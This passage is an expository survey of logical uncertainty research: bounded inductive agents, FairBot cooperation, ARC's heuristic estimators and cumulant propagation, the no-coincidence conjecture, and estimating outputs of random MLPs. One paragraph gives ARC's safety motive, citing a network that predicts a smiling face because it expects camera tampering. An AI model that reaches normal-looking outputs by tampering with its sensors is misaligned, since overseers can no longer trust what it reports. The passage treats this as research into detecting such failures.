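- If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate infinitely often, the agent must test it by following its advice on some occasions. Over these tests, the total of the rewards minus the promises must sink below every limit as the agent goes on rejecting the hypothesis.

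The agent may thus ignore a hypothesis that predicts high rewards only if the rewards repeatedly fall short of its predictions. Suppose that in round t the agent can take either a fixed sum or a ticket that pays the binary digit of pi in place 2^t, and that it cannot predict these digits better than chance.

One hypothesis always recommends the fixed sum and promises exactly that sum. The promised sum is always paid, so the agent's estimates must eventually be at least that high. Another hypothesis always recommends the digit and promises 0.49. Tests of it earn about 0.5 on average, so the estimates must eventually be at least 0.49 too. The same holds for promises ever closer to 0.5, so in the limit the estimates must reach 0.5 or the fixed sum, whichever is larger. Estimates may not exceed rewards on average, so the agent must earn that much. To do so, it must take the digit when the sum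 is below 0.5 and the sum when it is above 0.5, in all but a vanishing share of rounds.

The main result is that an algorithm can build such an agent for any list of hypotheses that a program can generate and run within a given time limit. The agent holds an auction in each round, in which each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to its current wealth. The highest bidder pays its bid, the agent follows its advice, and the bidder receives the actual reward. Every hypothesis also gets a small allowance each round, for example 1/(n × i²) for hypothesis i in round n. Each hypothesis's allowances add up to infinity over time, so none is shut out forever, but the total allowance per round shrinks to 0.

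The auction guarantees that after any finite number of rounds, the agent's total overestimate is no more than the total allowance, which in this example is about 12.3 after 1,000 rounds, or 0.012 per round. It gives no similar guarantee for how soon the agent finds the best advice. The agent also needs slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it judges, and Oesterheld and colleagues prove that this is unavoidable except in trivial cases.

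Boundedly rational inductive agents can handle choices in which a payoff depends on what the agent's own program chooses. Suppose the first option pays 0.5, and the second pays 1 if the program chooses the first option and 0 otherwise. A logically omniscient agent would know its choice in advance and would then prefer the other option, which is a contradiction. A boundedly rational inductive agent learns to choose the first option, because a hypothesis that predicts a payoff of 0.5 for it is always right.

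The theory has acknowledged limits. It does not provide odds for betting on Goldbach's conjecture, and it does not make an agent's estimates satisfy logical relations in the way a logical inductor's prices do. It also does not solve Benson-Tilsen's problem, because the agent learns to do what pays best in the round it faces. Once the agent knows that the digit is odd, keeping the $100 pays best.

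### Programs that predict each other

Two such agents may also have to predict each other. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that two of their agents, playing repeatedly but caring only about the current round, can settle arbitrarily close to any pattern of play that gives each more than it could secure alone, including steady cooperation. This can happen because the definition does not fix when an agent tests a hypothesis. If both test the advice to defect in the same rounds, each finds that defecting brings low rewards. The theorem does not determine which pattern two given agents will reach, or whether they will cooperate.

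Programs that can read each other's code have another way to cooperate. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, describes a program called FairBot, which cooperates exactly when it finds a proof in PA that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each one's decision depends on the other's. This follows from a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955: if PA proves "if there is a proof of S, then S", then PA proves S. Let S be "both FairBots cooperate". PA proves that if S had a proof, each program would find a proof that the other cooperates, and so both would cooperate. By Löb's theorem, PA therefore proves S, so both FairBots cooperate.

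A real program can't search for proofs forever. Two FairBots that look only at proofs up to a certain length still cooperate if the limit is high enough, but how high it must be is an open problem. A program could also run its opponent's code, and occasionally act without running it so that two such programs don't simulate each other forever.

A program facing an unfamiliar opponent may have to act before it can prove whether the opponent will cooperate. Levine suggests that it could then consult the probability a logical inductor assigns to "the opponent cooperates" while the search for proofs continues. He makes the suggestion in a single paragraph and offers no theorem about how such programs would play.

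In a single game, the price could be absurd, because the definition of a logical inductor permits any price on any one day. Over a long series of games, an opponent might look up the price and cooperate only when it is below 50 cents. A logical inductor's prices would then approach 50 cents, which is reasonable but doesn't help the program decide what to do. The program would also have to estimate how the opponent would respond to each of its own possible moves, including those it will not make, and logical induction gives no guarantee about those estimates.

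## Estimates from heuristic arguments, 2022 to 2026

A logical inductor puts a price on every sentence, and a style of argument affects those prices only after trading strategies that use it have made money. Hardy and Littlewood's reasoning about twin primes, for example, would not by itself change the price of the twin prime conjecture. In 2022 Christiano and colleagues at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit in Berkeley, asked the narrower question of how best to estimate one mathematical quantity, given a list of arguments about it.

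A heuristic estimator is a procedure that answers this question and may revise its estimate when given another argument. It always returns a number, even before it has any arguments, whereas a proof checker such as Lean gives no verdict on a statement without a valid proof. Like a proof checker, it does not search for arguments itself. It can also give the probability of a statement, by estimating a quantity that equals 1 if the statement is true and 0 if false.

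### Counting the solutions of a formula

A formula has 20 variables, each true or false, and 50 clauses. Each clause joins three literals with "or", such as "x₁ or not x₇ or x₁₂", where a literal is a variable or its negation. How many of the 2^20 = 1,048,576 ways of setting the variables make all 50 clauses true?

A clause is false only when all three of its literals are false, so 7/8 of the settings make it true. Somebody who knows nothing about how the clauses are related can use the presumption of independence and multiply:

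2^20 × (7/8)^50 ≈ 1,321.

Now suppose someone points out that two of the clauses share a literal and have no other variable in common. In half of the settings that literal is true, and so are both clauses. In the other half, each clause depends on its two remaining literals and is true with probability 3/4. Both clauses are therefore true in 1/2 + 1/2 × (3/4)² = 25/32 of the settings, whereas assuming independence gave (7/8)² = 49/64. The estimate should rise by a factor of 50/49, or about 1.02, to 1,348.

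If the shared variable has opposite signs in the two clauses, it always makes one of them true, and the other is true with probability 3/4. The factor is then 48/49, or about 0.98, and the estimate falls to 1,294. Both arguments are valid, but neither bounds the exact count.

The 50 clauses have 150 places for 20 variables, so each variable appears 7.5 times on average and there are hundreds of overlaps. Multiplying all the factors does not give an exact answer. For example, if eight clauses share one literal and nothing else, they form 28 pairs, and 28 factors of 50/49 multiply to 1.76, while a direct calculation with all eight clauses gives 1.60. A general theory needs a rule for combining arguments when nobody can do the direct calculation.

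### What an estimator should satisfy

Write G(Y | Π) for the estimate of a quantity Y given a set of arguments Π. Christiano and colleagues want G to behave like an average in probability theory, so it should return the right value for a plain constant and have these properties:

- **Linearity.** G(aX + bY | Π) = a × G(X | Π) + b × G(Y | Π) for any constants a and b. The estimated numbers of settings that do and do not satisfy the formula must therefore add up to 1,048,576.
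- **Respect for proofs.** Anyone who can prove that Y is at least 0 can turn the proof into an argument that keeps the estimate of Y from being negative, whatever other arguments are in Π.
- **Indifference to irrelevant detail.** Repeating arguments, reordering them or adding an irrelevant one does not change the estimate.
- **Presumption of independence.** If nothing in Π gives a reason to think that X and Y are related, then G(XY | Π) = G(X | Π) × G(Y | Π).

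The last property and the part about irrelevant arguments are informal, because nobody has defined exactly when an argument gives a reason to think two quantities are related.

Even linearity rules out some natural methods. One such method returns the midpoint of the best proven lower and upper bounds on a quantity. Suppose that A and B are each 0 or 1 and that nobody can prove anything more about them. The products AB, A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B) all lie between 0 and 1, so the midpoint method estimates each as 1/2. But exactly one of the products equals 1, so they sum to 1, while the estimates sum to 2. A sensible estimate for each is 1/4.

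Christiano and colleagues allow a valid argument to move the estimate further from the truth. Suppose that three unknown numbers are each 1 or −1, and that they are in fact 1, −1 and −1, so their sum is −1. The initial estimate of the sum is 0, and a proof that the first number is 1 raises the estimate to 1.

### Arguments chosen to mislead

A single misleading argument does limited harm, but someone who selects which arguments the estimator sees can do much more. Let Y be the sum of 300 numbers, of which 100 are 2 and 200 are −1, so that Y = 0. Suppose the estimator starts out treating each number as 2 with probability 1/3 and −1 with probability 2/3, so its first estimate of Y is 0, which is correct. Each argument is a proof of one number's value. Although all the proofs are valid, a person who reveals only the 2s can push the estimate up to 200.

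Letting an opponent reply does not solve this. If the opponent reveals a −1 after every 2, the estimate is still 100 after 200 arguments, because each 2 moves it twice as far as each −1. It returns to 0 only after the opponent reveals the remaining 100 numbers. Christiano and colleagues describe a version with infinitely many slowly shrinking terms, in which the sum is finite but the estimate grows without limit as the debate continues.

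Demski's trollable mathematician had a similar weakness. Eisenstat's prior avoids it by modelling how a reasoner learns each fact, but a heuristic estimator gets no information about who chose its arguments or why.

The main open problem is therefore to find an estimator that accepts good informal arguments and then sticks to them. If mathematicians have a convincing argument that Y is about μ, it should be possible to write that argument out as a formal π such that

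G(Y | Π) ≈ μ for every set of arguments Π that contains π.

An adversary may pick some of the arguments in Π. For twin primes, even a clever selection should not move the estimate far from Hardy and Littlewood's figure, since a real reason to change that figure would be a major discovery in number theory. Someone could cheat by programming the accepted answers into the estimator, so Christiano and colleagues planned to keep some test cases private.

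They think the requirement can be met because selection seems to cause lasting trouble only for badly behaved quantities, such as the infinite sum. They have not proved this, and they admit that the whole project would be in question if selected arguments could also mislead an estimator about ordinary quantities.

### Why the simple candidate fails

Christiano and colleagues suggest starting with circuits, which compute an output from their inputs using a fixed series of simple operations called gates. The crudest method treats the inputs to every gate as independent. In one of their examples, a circuit has three inputs, each 0 or 1, and its last gate outputs 1 if exactly one of two earlier gates does. The crude method gives each earlier gate a 3/8 chance of outputting 1, so it estimates the circuit's chance of outputting 1 as 2 × 3/8 × 5/8 = 30/64, or about 0.47. But the two earlier gates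 share an input, so they aren't independent. The circuit outputs 1 for only two of the eight possible input combinations, so the correct probability is 0.25.

Christiano and colleagues propose a better method, cumulant propagation, which tracks some of these relations in circuits that add and multiply ordinary numbers. The covariance of two quantities is the average of their product minus the product of their averages, and it is 0 if they are independent. Cumulants extend covariance to three or more quantities, measuring the relations among them that relations within smaller groups do not account for. The estimator calculates the cumulants specified by an argument and sets all the others to 0, which generalises the presumption of independence.

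The method satisfies linearity but not respect for proofs. Suppose that X, Y and Z each average 0 and have variance 1, so their squares average 1. Arguments have shown that the covariance of X and Y is 0.9, and so is that of Y and Z. No argument mentions X and Z, so the method takes their covariance to be 0. It then estimates the average of (X − 2Y + Z)² as follows:

1. The squares X², 4Y² and Z² contribute 1 + 4 + 1 = 6.
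2. The products −4XY and −4YZ contribute −3.6 each.
3. The product 2XZ contributes 0.
4. The total is 6 − 7.2 = −1.2.

A square is never negative, so its average can't be negative either. The mistake was to assume that X and Z are unrelated when both are closely related to Y. A more reasonable guess for their covariance is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which changes the estimate to 0.42. This repair works for covariances, but the same problem arises for relations among more variables, and Christiano and colleagues know of no repair for those that avoids an exponential increase in computing time. Replacing every impossible negative estimate with 0 would discard the information in the arguments, and the simple version of this would also violate linearity.

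### Estimating one's own later estimates

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) looked for further conditions in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, because linearity and respect for proofs do not constrain an estimator enough. Eric Neyman, a coauthor, had found a way to satisfy both conditions for circuits by solving a large system of linear constraints, but uninformative arguments change its estimates.

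The new idea is that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. Let Y be the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. Before anyone calculates a digit, each should count as 4.5, the average of 0 to 9, so the estimate of Y is 20 × 4.5 = 90. The digit for √101 is 5, which raises the estimate to 90.5. The digit for √102 is 4, which brings it back to 90. Once all twenty digits are known, the estimate is the exact sum, 78.

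Now ask the estimator, before any calculation, what its estimate will be after the first digit. That later estimate could be anything from 85.5 to 94.5, depending on the digit, and the average of the ten possibilities is 90. If the answer were 92, the estimator should have been returning 92 already. The condition of iterated estimation generalises this. For any set of arguments Π and any smaller set Π′ taken from it,

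G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′).

A further condition, error orthogonality, applies the same idea to other quantities. If the estimate of Y tended to be too low whenever the estimate of X was high, anyone could improve it by adding a small multiple of the estimate of X. The condition rules this out. For any two sets Π₁ and Π₂ taken from Π,

G((Y − G(Y | Π)) × G(X | Π₁) | Π₂) = 0.

Both conditions are attractive because ordinary conditional averages obey analogous laws, but the conditions are little help in finding an estimator. A programmer might be able to satisfy iterated estimation by making the program detect questions about its own later estimates and return its current one, without improving any other estimate. Even the simplest question the conditions apply to contains the estimator's entire code. The conditions therefore do not determine what the estimator should return for a simple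 sum or product.

In response, Christiano and colleagues tried a condition that avoids self-reference. They required that, over a probability distribution of problems, the estimator's errors average 0 and be uncorrelated with each estimate it combines. Linear regression, the standard method for finding the best weighted sum of several predictors, achieves this in principle.

The weights are hard to calculate. One of their test problems is to estimate the average product of normally distributed variables with mean 0. This average is a sum with one term for each way of dividing the variables into pairs, and 20 variables can be paired in 654,729,075 ways. Each argument is a sum of the terms for some of these pairings, and the right weights for two arguments depend on how many pairings they share. Christiano and colleagues prove that counting the shared pairings is at least as hard as counting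 the solutions of a formula with three-literal clauses. Merging two estimates perfectly would therefore require solving the kind of problem that the estimator was meant to make estimates about. They found a way to merge arguments approximately that is efficient unless the arguments overlap too much.

Their other test problem is the permanent of a square grid of numbers. To calculate it, choose one entry from each row so that no two are in the same column, multiply them, and add up the products for all possible choices. For the grid

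| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 |

the permanent is 2. There are six possible choices, so three simple estimates are six times the product of the row averages, which is 2, six times the product of the column averages, about 2.67, and six times the cube of the overall average, about 2.82. A natural way to merge them is to start with the overall estimate and correct it once for the rows and once for the columns, which gives 2 × 2.67 ÷ 2.82 ≈ 1.89.

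This merged estimate is never negative for a grid without negative entries, but it fails the condition on average errors. Linear regression meets that condition but gives a negative estimate for a grid with a single 1 and eight 0s. The choice of distribution is also arbitrary. Christiano and colleagues concluded that the condition on average errors is not an adequate substitute for iterated estimation and error orthogonality. They still think a good estimator, if one exists, should satisfy some version of the principle about unpredictable errors.

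### Coincidences and reasons

The presumption of independence sometimes gives a very low probability to something that turns out to be true. In 1853 Pafnuty Chebyshev noticed that primes leave a remainder of 3 on division by 4 slightly more often than a remainder of 1. Up to 100, 13 primes leave a remainder of 3 and 11 leave a remainder of 1. Under the presumption of independence, neither remainder should be favoured. Mathematicians later explained the difference with a heuristic argument that primes and their powers, taken together, split evenly between the two remainders. The square of an odd prime always leaves a remainder of 1, so the primes alone should lean towards 3.

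Christiano and colleagues believe that mathematicians have found an explanation of this kind for most well-studied regularities, including many that nobody has proved. In 2023, the mathematician Timothy Gowers similarly claimed that every apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics has a reason. Neither claim is precise enough to test, because neither includes a definition of what counts as a reason.

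In 2025 Neyman, who works at ARC, proposed a precise version, the computational no-coincidence conjecture. It concerns reversible circuits, in which different inputs always produce different outputs. Let C be a reversible circuit that maps 3n-bit strings to 3n-bit strings, and let P(C) be the property that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros.

It would be an extraordinary coincidence for P(C) to hold for a random circuit. Of the circuit's possible inputs, 2^(2n) end in n zeros, and each has about a 1 in 2^n chance of producing an output that also ends in n zeros. The expected number of exceptions to P(C) is therefore about 2^n, and the chance of having none is about e^(−2^n). For n = 10, that is about 1 in 10^445.

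The conjecture is that there is an algorithm V, running in polynomial time, that takes a circuit C and a string π and meets two conditions:

- For every C with property P(C), there is a string π, of length at most polynomial in the size of C, such that V(C, π) = 1.
- For 99 per cent of random reversible circuits C, no string π gives V(C, π) = 1.

The string π acts as the reason for the coincidence. It can be weaker than a proof, because V is allowed to accept some circuits that lack the property, but V must reject almost all random circuits.

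Refuting the conjecture would be at least as hard as proving P ≠ NP. If P = NP, V could quickly determine whether C has the property without looking at π. Proving the conjecture also looks difficult, since it requires a reason for every circuit with the property, however strange its design. A proof might also show only that the strings exist, without showing how to find them.

### Competing with random sampling

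Random sampling is the obvious alternative to these methods. In the example with 50 clauses, one could try 10,000 random settings of the variables and count how many satisfy the formula. If the estimate of 1,321 is right, about 13 will. Sampling also satisfies the bare definition of a heuristic estimator, and its accuracy does not depend on noticing relations between clauses.

Christiano and colleagues nevertheless prefer deductive estimators, which work from the structure of the problem, to sampling. A sample can show that a circuit usually outputs 1, but not why. Sampling is also useless for very rare events. SHA-256 is a standard cryptographic function with a 256-bit output. Treating the results of its internal steps as independent gives a chance of 2^−256 that a random input produces only zeros, and a chance of 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, that at least one of the 2^256 possible 256-bit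 inputs does. A sample would need about 2^256 inputs to distinguish a chance of 2^−256 from one of 2^−512.

ARC's matching sampling principle is roughly that a deductive method should be able to estimate any neural network's average output at least as accurately as random sampling does with the same amount of computation, provided that the method is given suitable advice about the network's structure. This standard makes progress easier to measure, because researchers can compare errors and amounts of computation without first agreeing on what counts as a good explanation.

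Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, met this standard for one class of networks. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) consists of layers of units, and its width, n, is the number of units in a layer. Each unit multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by numbers called weights and adds up the results. Units in the hidden layers, which lie between the input and the output, then apply a fixed function to this sum, commonly the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative numbers with 0.

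Wu and colleagues choose the weights at random, keep them fixed, and try to estimate that network's average output over normally distributed inputs. Averaging over all possible weights as well would be much easier. Similarly, in the example of the formula with 50 clauses, 1,321 is exactly the average number of solutions over all formulas with randomly drawn clauses, but any one formula may have far more or far fewer.

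For a single unit, the answer follows from a short calculation. If the sum it receives is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, its average output after the ReLU is 1/√(2π), or about 0.40. The method extends this to whole layers with an improved form of cumulant propagation:

1. Choose the highest order K of cumulants to track. Order 1 covers averages and order 2 covers variances and covariances, while higher orders measure how far the values depart from a normal distribution.
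2. Start with the inputs, which have averages of 0, variances of 1 and no other non-zero cumulants.
3. At each set of weights, calculate the cumulants of the weighted sums from those of the previous layer.
4. At each ReLU or similar function, approximate the function by a series of polynomials and keep only the terms that matter most.
5. At the end, report the estimated averages of the outputs.

Dropping terms in step 4 adds little error in a wide network because different units are only weakly related. Their covariance is typically around 1/√n for a network of width n, and the series involves powers of it. At width 256, the covariance is about 1/16 and its third power is about 1/4,096. A unit's own variance does not shrink as the network gets wider, so Wu and colleagues separately handle terms in which the same unit appears more than once.

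One pass through the network takes about n² operations per layer, and sampling needs about 1/ε² passes to bring the average squared error down to ε², so its total number of operations is proportional to n²/ε². Wu and colleagues prove that their basic method needs no more operations than this, apart from constant factors. A faster version stores the largest tables of cumulants in compressed form and needs only about n/ε² operations, as long as ε² is no larger than about 1/n². It therefore needs fewer operations than sampling by a factor proportional to the width.

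They also tested the method on ReLU networks of width 256 with four hidden layers. It did better than sampling at computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. Its advantage in estimating the probability of extreme outputs grew as those outputs became rarer. The estimates change smoothly with the weights, so Wu and colleagues could also use them for training. They trained one network to imitate a random network of a different width without running samples through either.

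### Deep, narrow and trained networks

The proofs treat the number of hidden layers, L, as fixed while the width, n, grows. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error, relative to the variance of the output, is at most (L/n)^K times a constant that depends on K. With four hidden layers of width 256, L/n is 1/64, so each additional order of cumulants could make the estimate much more accurate. With 128 layers of the same width, L/n is 1/2, so each additional order would only halve (L/n)^K while greatly increasing the computation required. The method is therefore much less promising for networks that are deep compared with their width.

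The theorems cover networks that apply polynomials in their hidden layers, but Wu and colleagues expect them to extend to other functions. The experiments with ReLU networks support this expectation.

A more serious difficulty is that the guarantee is an average over independent random weights, but training adjusts the weights together until the network does something useful. For random networks, the method can track every cumulant up to a chosen order and needs no advice. In a trained network, the important relations between units may be high-order ones that the method drops, and tracking all relations up to that order would take too much computation. Somebody would then have to supply arguments that identify the important ones, and the problems of merging and selecting arguments would return.

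ARC's interest in heuristic arguments comes from AI safety. Developers mostly judge a network by running it on examples, but they would need about a billion examples to see a catastrophic failure that happens once in a billion inputs. A deductive estimate might reveal the risk before anyone observes a failure, and training could then reduce it. ARC also hopes to detect when a network gives a normal-looking answer for an abnormal reason. In an example from Christiano and colleagues, a network predicts that a camera will show a smiling face. Usually it does so because it predicts that a smiling person will be in the room, but it could make the same prediction because it predicts that someone will tamper with the camera.

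These uses require arguments about large trained networks, and it is doubtful that anyone can find them. The no-coincidence conjecture would guarantee only that reasons exist. Christiano and colleagues suspect that to merge arguments perfectly, an estimator would need separate advice about every pair, or 499,500 pairs for 1,000 arguments. Deductive methods also need a mathematical description of the inputs. Such descriptions exist for the examples that Wu and colleagues give, which are board games, formal mathematics and simulated physical environments, but nobody has one for the text and images used to train most large networks.

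ARC has a partial answer to the problem of finding arguments. They do not have to make sense to people, so a computer could search for them, in the same way that training searches for weights. The search needs a way to tell good arguments from bad ones, and Christiano and colleagues suggest a rough score for an argument π about a statement S:

log G(S | π) − length of π.

Suppose S is the statement that a circuit with n inputs always outputs 1. Checking all 2^n inputs makes S certain, but that argument is so long that it scores very badly. A short argument that makes S merely likely scores much better. The authors consider the formula too crude, because some steps in an argument are more surprising than others. But it would favour arguments that find a common cause over those that list favourable cases, so it might also help against selected arguments.

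The 2026 results strengthen ARC's case that deduction can compete with sampling, because it does so for wide random networks in both theory and practice. They do not yet resolve the doubt about finding arguments, since these networks have no learned structure to explain. A more direct test would use a small trained network whose inputs have an exact mathematical description. Researchers could supply arguments about what the network has learned, measure the computation needed to find them, and compare the resulting estimate with one from sampling that used the same amount of computation.

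## The fields that work on nearby questions, and the case for and against joining in

Logical uncertainty does not belong to any one field, but several established fields study questions close to it. One especially close line of work examines what a Bayesian can learn if an algorithm has to calculate her probabilities, and another examines how much computation it takes to know a mathematical fact.

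### Bayesians whose probabilities are computable

In *Algorithmic Randomness and the Weak Merging of Computable Probability Measures*, Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando (2026) consider an agent who watches an endless sequence of zeros and ones, such as the results of coin tosses. Her prior gives every finite string a positive probability, and an algorithm can calculate these probabilities to any precision. The prior is otherwise unrestricted. She updates by Bayes' theorem and has unlimited time to calculate.

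The basic guarantee for such an agent is a theorem that Paul Lévy proved in the 1930s. Suppose she estimates a quantity that depends on the whole sequence by recalculating its expected value after each toss. With probability 1 under her own prior, these expected values converge to the true value.

Like Gaifman and Snir's convergence theorem, it allows exceptions, as long as the agent's prior gives them a total probability of 0. For example, an agent who is certain that a coin is fair will never stop expecting a tail, even if every toss lands heads.

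*Algorithmic Randomness, Effective Disintegrations, and Rates of Convergence to the Truth* (Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando, 2024) uses algorithmic randomness to work out which sequences are safe. Algorithmic randomness is the study of which individual sequences pass every randomness test that an algorithm can carry out. A test gives each sequence a score that an algorithm can approximate from below, and the average score under the agent's prior must be finite. A sequence fails if its score is infinite. For a fair coin, one such test counts the heads before the first tail. The average score is 1, but the sequence with only heads has an infinite score, so it fails.

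A sequence is Martin-Löf random if it passes every test of this kind, and Schnorr random if it passes every such test whose average score an algorithm can calculate. For one natural class of quantities, the Schnorr random sequences are exactly those on which the agent's expected values always converge to the truth. Huttegger and colleagues also determine when an algorithm can compute how many observations the agent needs to get within a given margin of the truth.

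Their 2026 paper is about when two forecasters come to agree. Suppose one is certain that a coin is fair, and the other gives probability 1/2 to its being fair and 1/2 to its landing heads 90 per cent of the time. If about half the tosses land heads, the second forecaster's probability of heads soon approaches 0.5. If every toss lands heads, it approaches 0.9 while the first forecaster's stays at 0.5, so the two never agree.

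Huttegger and colleagues measure the disagreement at each toss by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This is the average, by the first forecaster's probabilities, of the logarithm of her probability for the outcome divided by the other's. For forecasts of 0.5 and 0.9 it is

½ ln(0.5/0.9) + ½ ln(0.5/0.1) ≈ 0.51.

If every toss lands heads, each toss eventually adds about 0.51, so the total disagreement is infinite. But the first forecaster expects a total of at most ln 2, or about 0.69, because the second gives every string at least half the probability that she does. A sequence is random by the first forecaster's prior exactly when the total stays finite for every suitable second forecaster. This is Martin-Löf randomness if "suitable" means only that the expected total is finite, and Schnorr randomness if the expected total must also be computable.

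We learn little about orderly sequences from these theorems. A sequence that a program can print counts as random for the agent only if she gave that entire sequence a positive probability. If she gave the full sequence of binary digits of pi a probability of 1/2, she would be almost certain of the next digit after seeing a few dozen correct ones. But to work out her own forecast, she would have to calculate that digit. Her uncertainty is empirical, because it is about which sequence she is watching, and she never has to bet on a calculation she has not finished.

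Mercier and colleagues list papers by their co-author Josiah Lopez-Wild as part of the same programme. In their own contribution to it, they show that no computable prior over the sentences of Peano arithmetic can be coherent, although computable priors over coin tosses are easy to find.

### Aaronson on knowing a mathematical fact

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, argues in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2013) that what a person knows depends on what she can work out efficiently. When he wrote, the largest known prime was 2^43,112,609 − 1, which has almost 13 million digits. He asks why nobody can beat the record by naming "the first prime larger than 2^43,112,609 − 1". That number exists and is prime, and a program could eventually find it.

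His answer is that an algorithm can write out the digits of 2^k − 1 in a number of steps proportional to the number of digits. Nobody has proved that any algorithm can find the next prime in a number of steps that grows only as a power of the number of digits. Testing each candidate is fast, but there might be too many candidates to test. If somebody proved Cramér's conjecture that gaps between primes near x are never much longer than (ln x)², the search would be provably fast, and the next prime would count as known.

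Aaronson applies the same idea to logical omniscience. Someone who can multiply has a method for finding products quickly, not an infinite list of them in her head, and much of what we call knowledge may be like this. The familiar difficulty is that if people know everything that follows from their knowledge by one easy step, they also know everything that follows by any chain of such steps, including all theorems. Aaronson points to rules that Alan Cobham published in 1965 for building efficient procedures out of simpler ones. The rules let one procedure use another's output but limit how fast the outputs can grow, and they produce exactly the functions that algorithms can compute in polynomial time. Aaronson offers them as a model for philosophers, rather than as a finished theory of knowledge.

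The approach is less useful for a single statement. Complexity theory measures how the work grows as the numbers get larger, but "8051 is prime" involves only one number, and a program with the answer stored in it could output it immediately. The approach also sorts facts into known and unknown, whereas someone who has only tried dividing 8051 by four numbers needs a probability that it is prime.

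Interactive proofs, which Aaronson also discusses, do involve probabilities. Suppose a powerful computer reports that two networks are different, however their points are labelled. In each round, a checker secretly picks one of the networks at random, shuffles its labels and asks the computer which one it was. If the networks differ, the computer can always answer correctly. If they are the same, it can only guess, and its chance of passing 20 rounds is about one in a million. The checker can therefore become convinced without seeing a written proof. But one in a million is the chance that a false claim would pass. To calculate the probability that the claim is true, the checker also needs a probability for it before the first round, which a theory of logical uncertainty would have to supply.

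### What the neighbouring fields ask

Online learning is the theory of forecasters who make one prediction after another and try to do as well as the best expert in a group. It applies to mathematics if the forecaster predicts the results of long calculations and learns each result only when the calculation ends. Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) include a careful report on the problem of these delays. If the n-th result arrives after a delay of about eⁿ rounds, only about ln T results have arrived by round T, and no method can do as well as the best expert. If the delays grow more slowly than the number of rounds, existing methods work.

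The reviewer of the paper by Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor asked what happens with longer delays when the forecaster uses the simplest standard method. That method averages the experts' predictions, with weights that shrink exponentially with each expert's past errors. The paper had used a more complicated algorithm without explaining why the simple one would not work.

In number theory, Yuan mentions an argument by Kent Boklan and John Conway that there are no Fermat primes beyond the five known ones. A Fermat number has the form 2^(2ⁿ) + 1, and is prime for n from 0 to 4 and composite for n from 5 to 32. If the chance that each later one is prime is 1 divided by its natural logarithm, the expected number of further Fermat primes is about 3 × 10^−10. But every prime factor of a Fermat number is 1 more than a multiple of 2^(n+2), which rules out all small factors. Correcting for this raises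 the estimate more than 40 times, to about 1.5 × 10^−8. Another Fermat prime is very unlikely on either estimate, but neither includes the chance that somebody has missed another relation of this kind.

The Poincaré conjecture, about when a three-dimensional space is a sphere, is a good case for philosophers. In the discussion below Yuan's article at the n-Category Café, a mathematics blog, David Corfield quotes the mathematician John Morgan, who says experts had no consensus on the conjecture until William Thurston proposed a broader one that implies it and found evidence for the broader one. They then came to believe both, although the evidence did not bear directly on Poincaré's.

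Morgan calls this paradoxical, but the arithmetic is simple. Suppose the broad conjecture, which implies Poincaré's, starts at a probability of 0.3 and Poincaré's starts at 0.5. The probability that Poincaré's is true if the broad one is false is then 2/7. If evidence raises the broad conjecture to 0.7 and leaves that 2/7 unchanged, Poincaré's rises to 0.7 + 0.3 × 2/7, or about 0.79. The calculation doesn't explain why the 2/7 should stay the same. Grigori Perelman later proved both conjectures.

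| Field | Its question | Its tools | How the question differs from logical uncertainty | A question for a newcomer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical logic | What follows from given axioms? | Proofs, models, computability | A statement follows or it doesn't, without degrees | Levine asks how long proofs based on Löb's theorem have to be |
| Philosophy of mathematics | What justifies belief in a mathematical claim? | Case studies, analysis of arguments | It seldom asks for a number or an algorithm | How much should evidence for a broad conjecture support a special case? Corfield's example in the discussion of Yuan's article raises this |
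| Bayesian epistemology | How should evidence change beliefs? | Dutch books, accuracy arguments | It usually assumes logical omniscience | Mercier and colleagues ask for a useful computable prior that respects the implications a reasoner has learned |
| Algorithmic randomness | Which sequences pass every algorithmic test? | Tests, computable probabilities | The agent is unsure of data, not of calculations | Huttegger and colleagues treat only some cases between agreeing on the next outcome and agreeing on the whole future. What happens in the others? |
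| Computational complexity | How does the work grow with the size of the problem? | Algorithms, proofs that one problem is as hard as another | It concerns families of problems, not single statements | Does every circuit with a certain unlikely property have a short reason for it, as Neyman conjectures? |
| Online learning | How close can a forecaster come to the best expert? | Weighted averages, bounds on total error | It scores forecasts by results, and some statements never get one | Does exponential weighting work under very long delays? A reviewer for Open Philanthropy asked this |
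| Probabilistic number theory | How are primes and similar objects distributed? | Random models, limit theorems | It estimates quantities but not the risk of a missed relation | How many more Fermat primes should we expect, given all known restrictions? Yuan points to Boklan and Conway |

Terence Tao pointed readers of Yuan's article to another attempt within complexity theory, Boaz Barak's proposal to describe the beliefs of a reasoner with limited computing power by a pseudo-distribution. A pseudo-distribution gives averages for simple expressions and passes a limited set of checks, such as that squares never have negative averages, but there may be no genuine probability distribution with those averages. Tao warned that the idea did not yet have much of a rigorous framework. John Baez suggested looking at economists' work on bounded rationality, which takes into account the time and effort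 that reasoning takes.

### Reasons to join

Mathematicians already reason under logical uncertainty but have no agreed theory of it, and Yuan bases his case to them on this. They hold opinions about conjectures, and in some areas they use detailed rules, such as the Cohen–Lenstra heuristics, which give probabilities for properties of number fields. Yuan hoped, "speaking very speculatively", that logical induction would help to explain such arguments.

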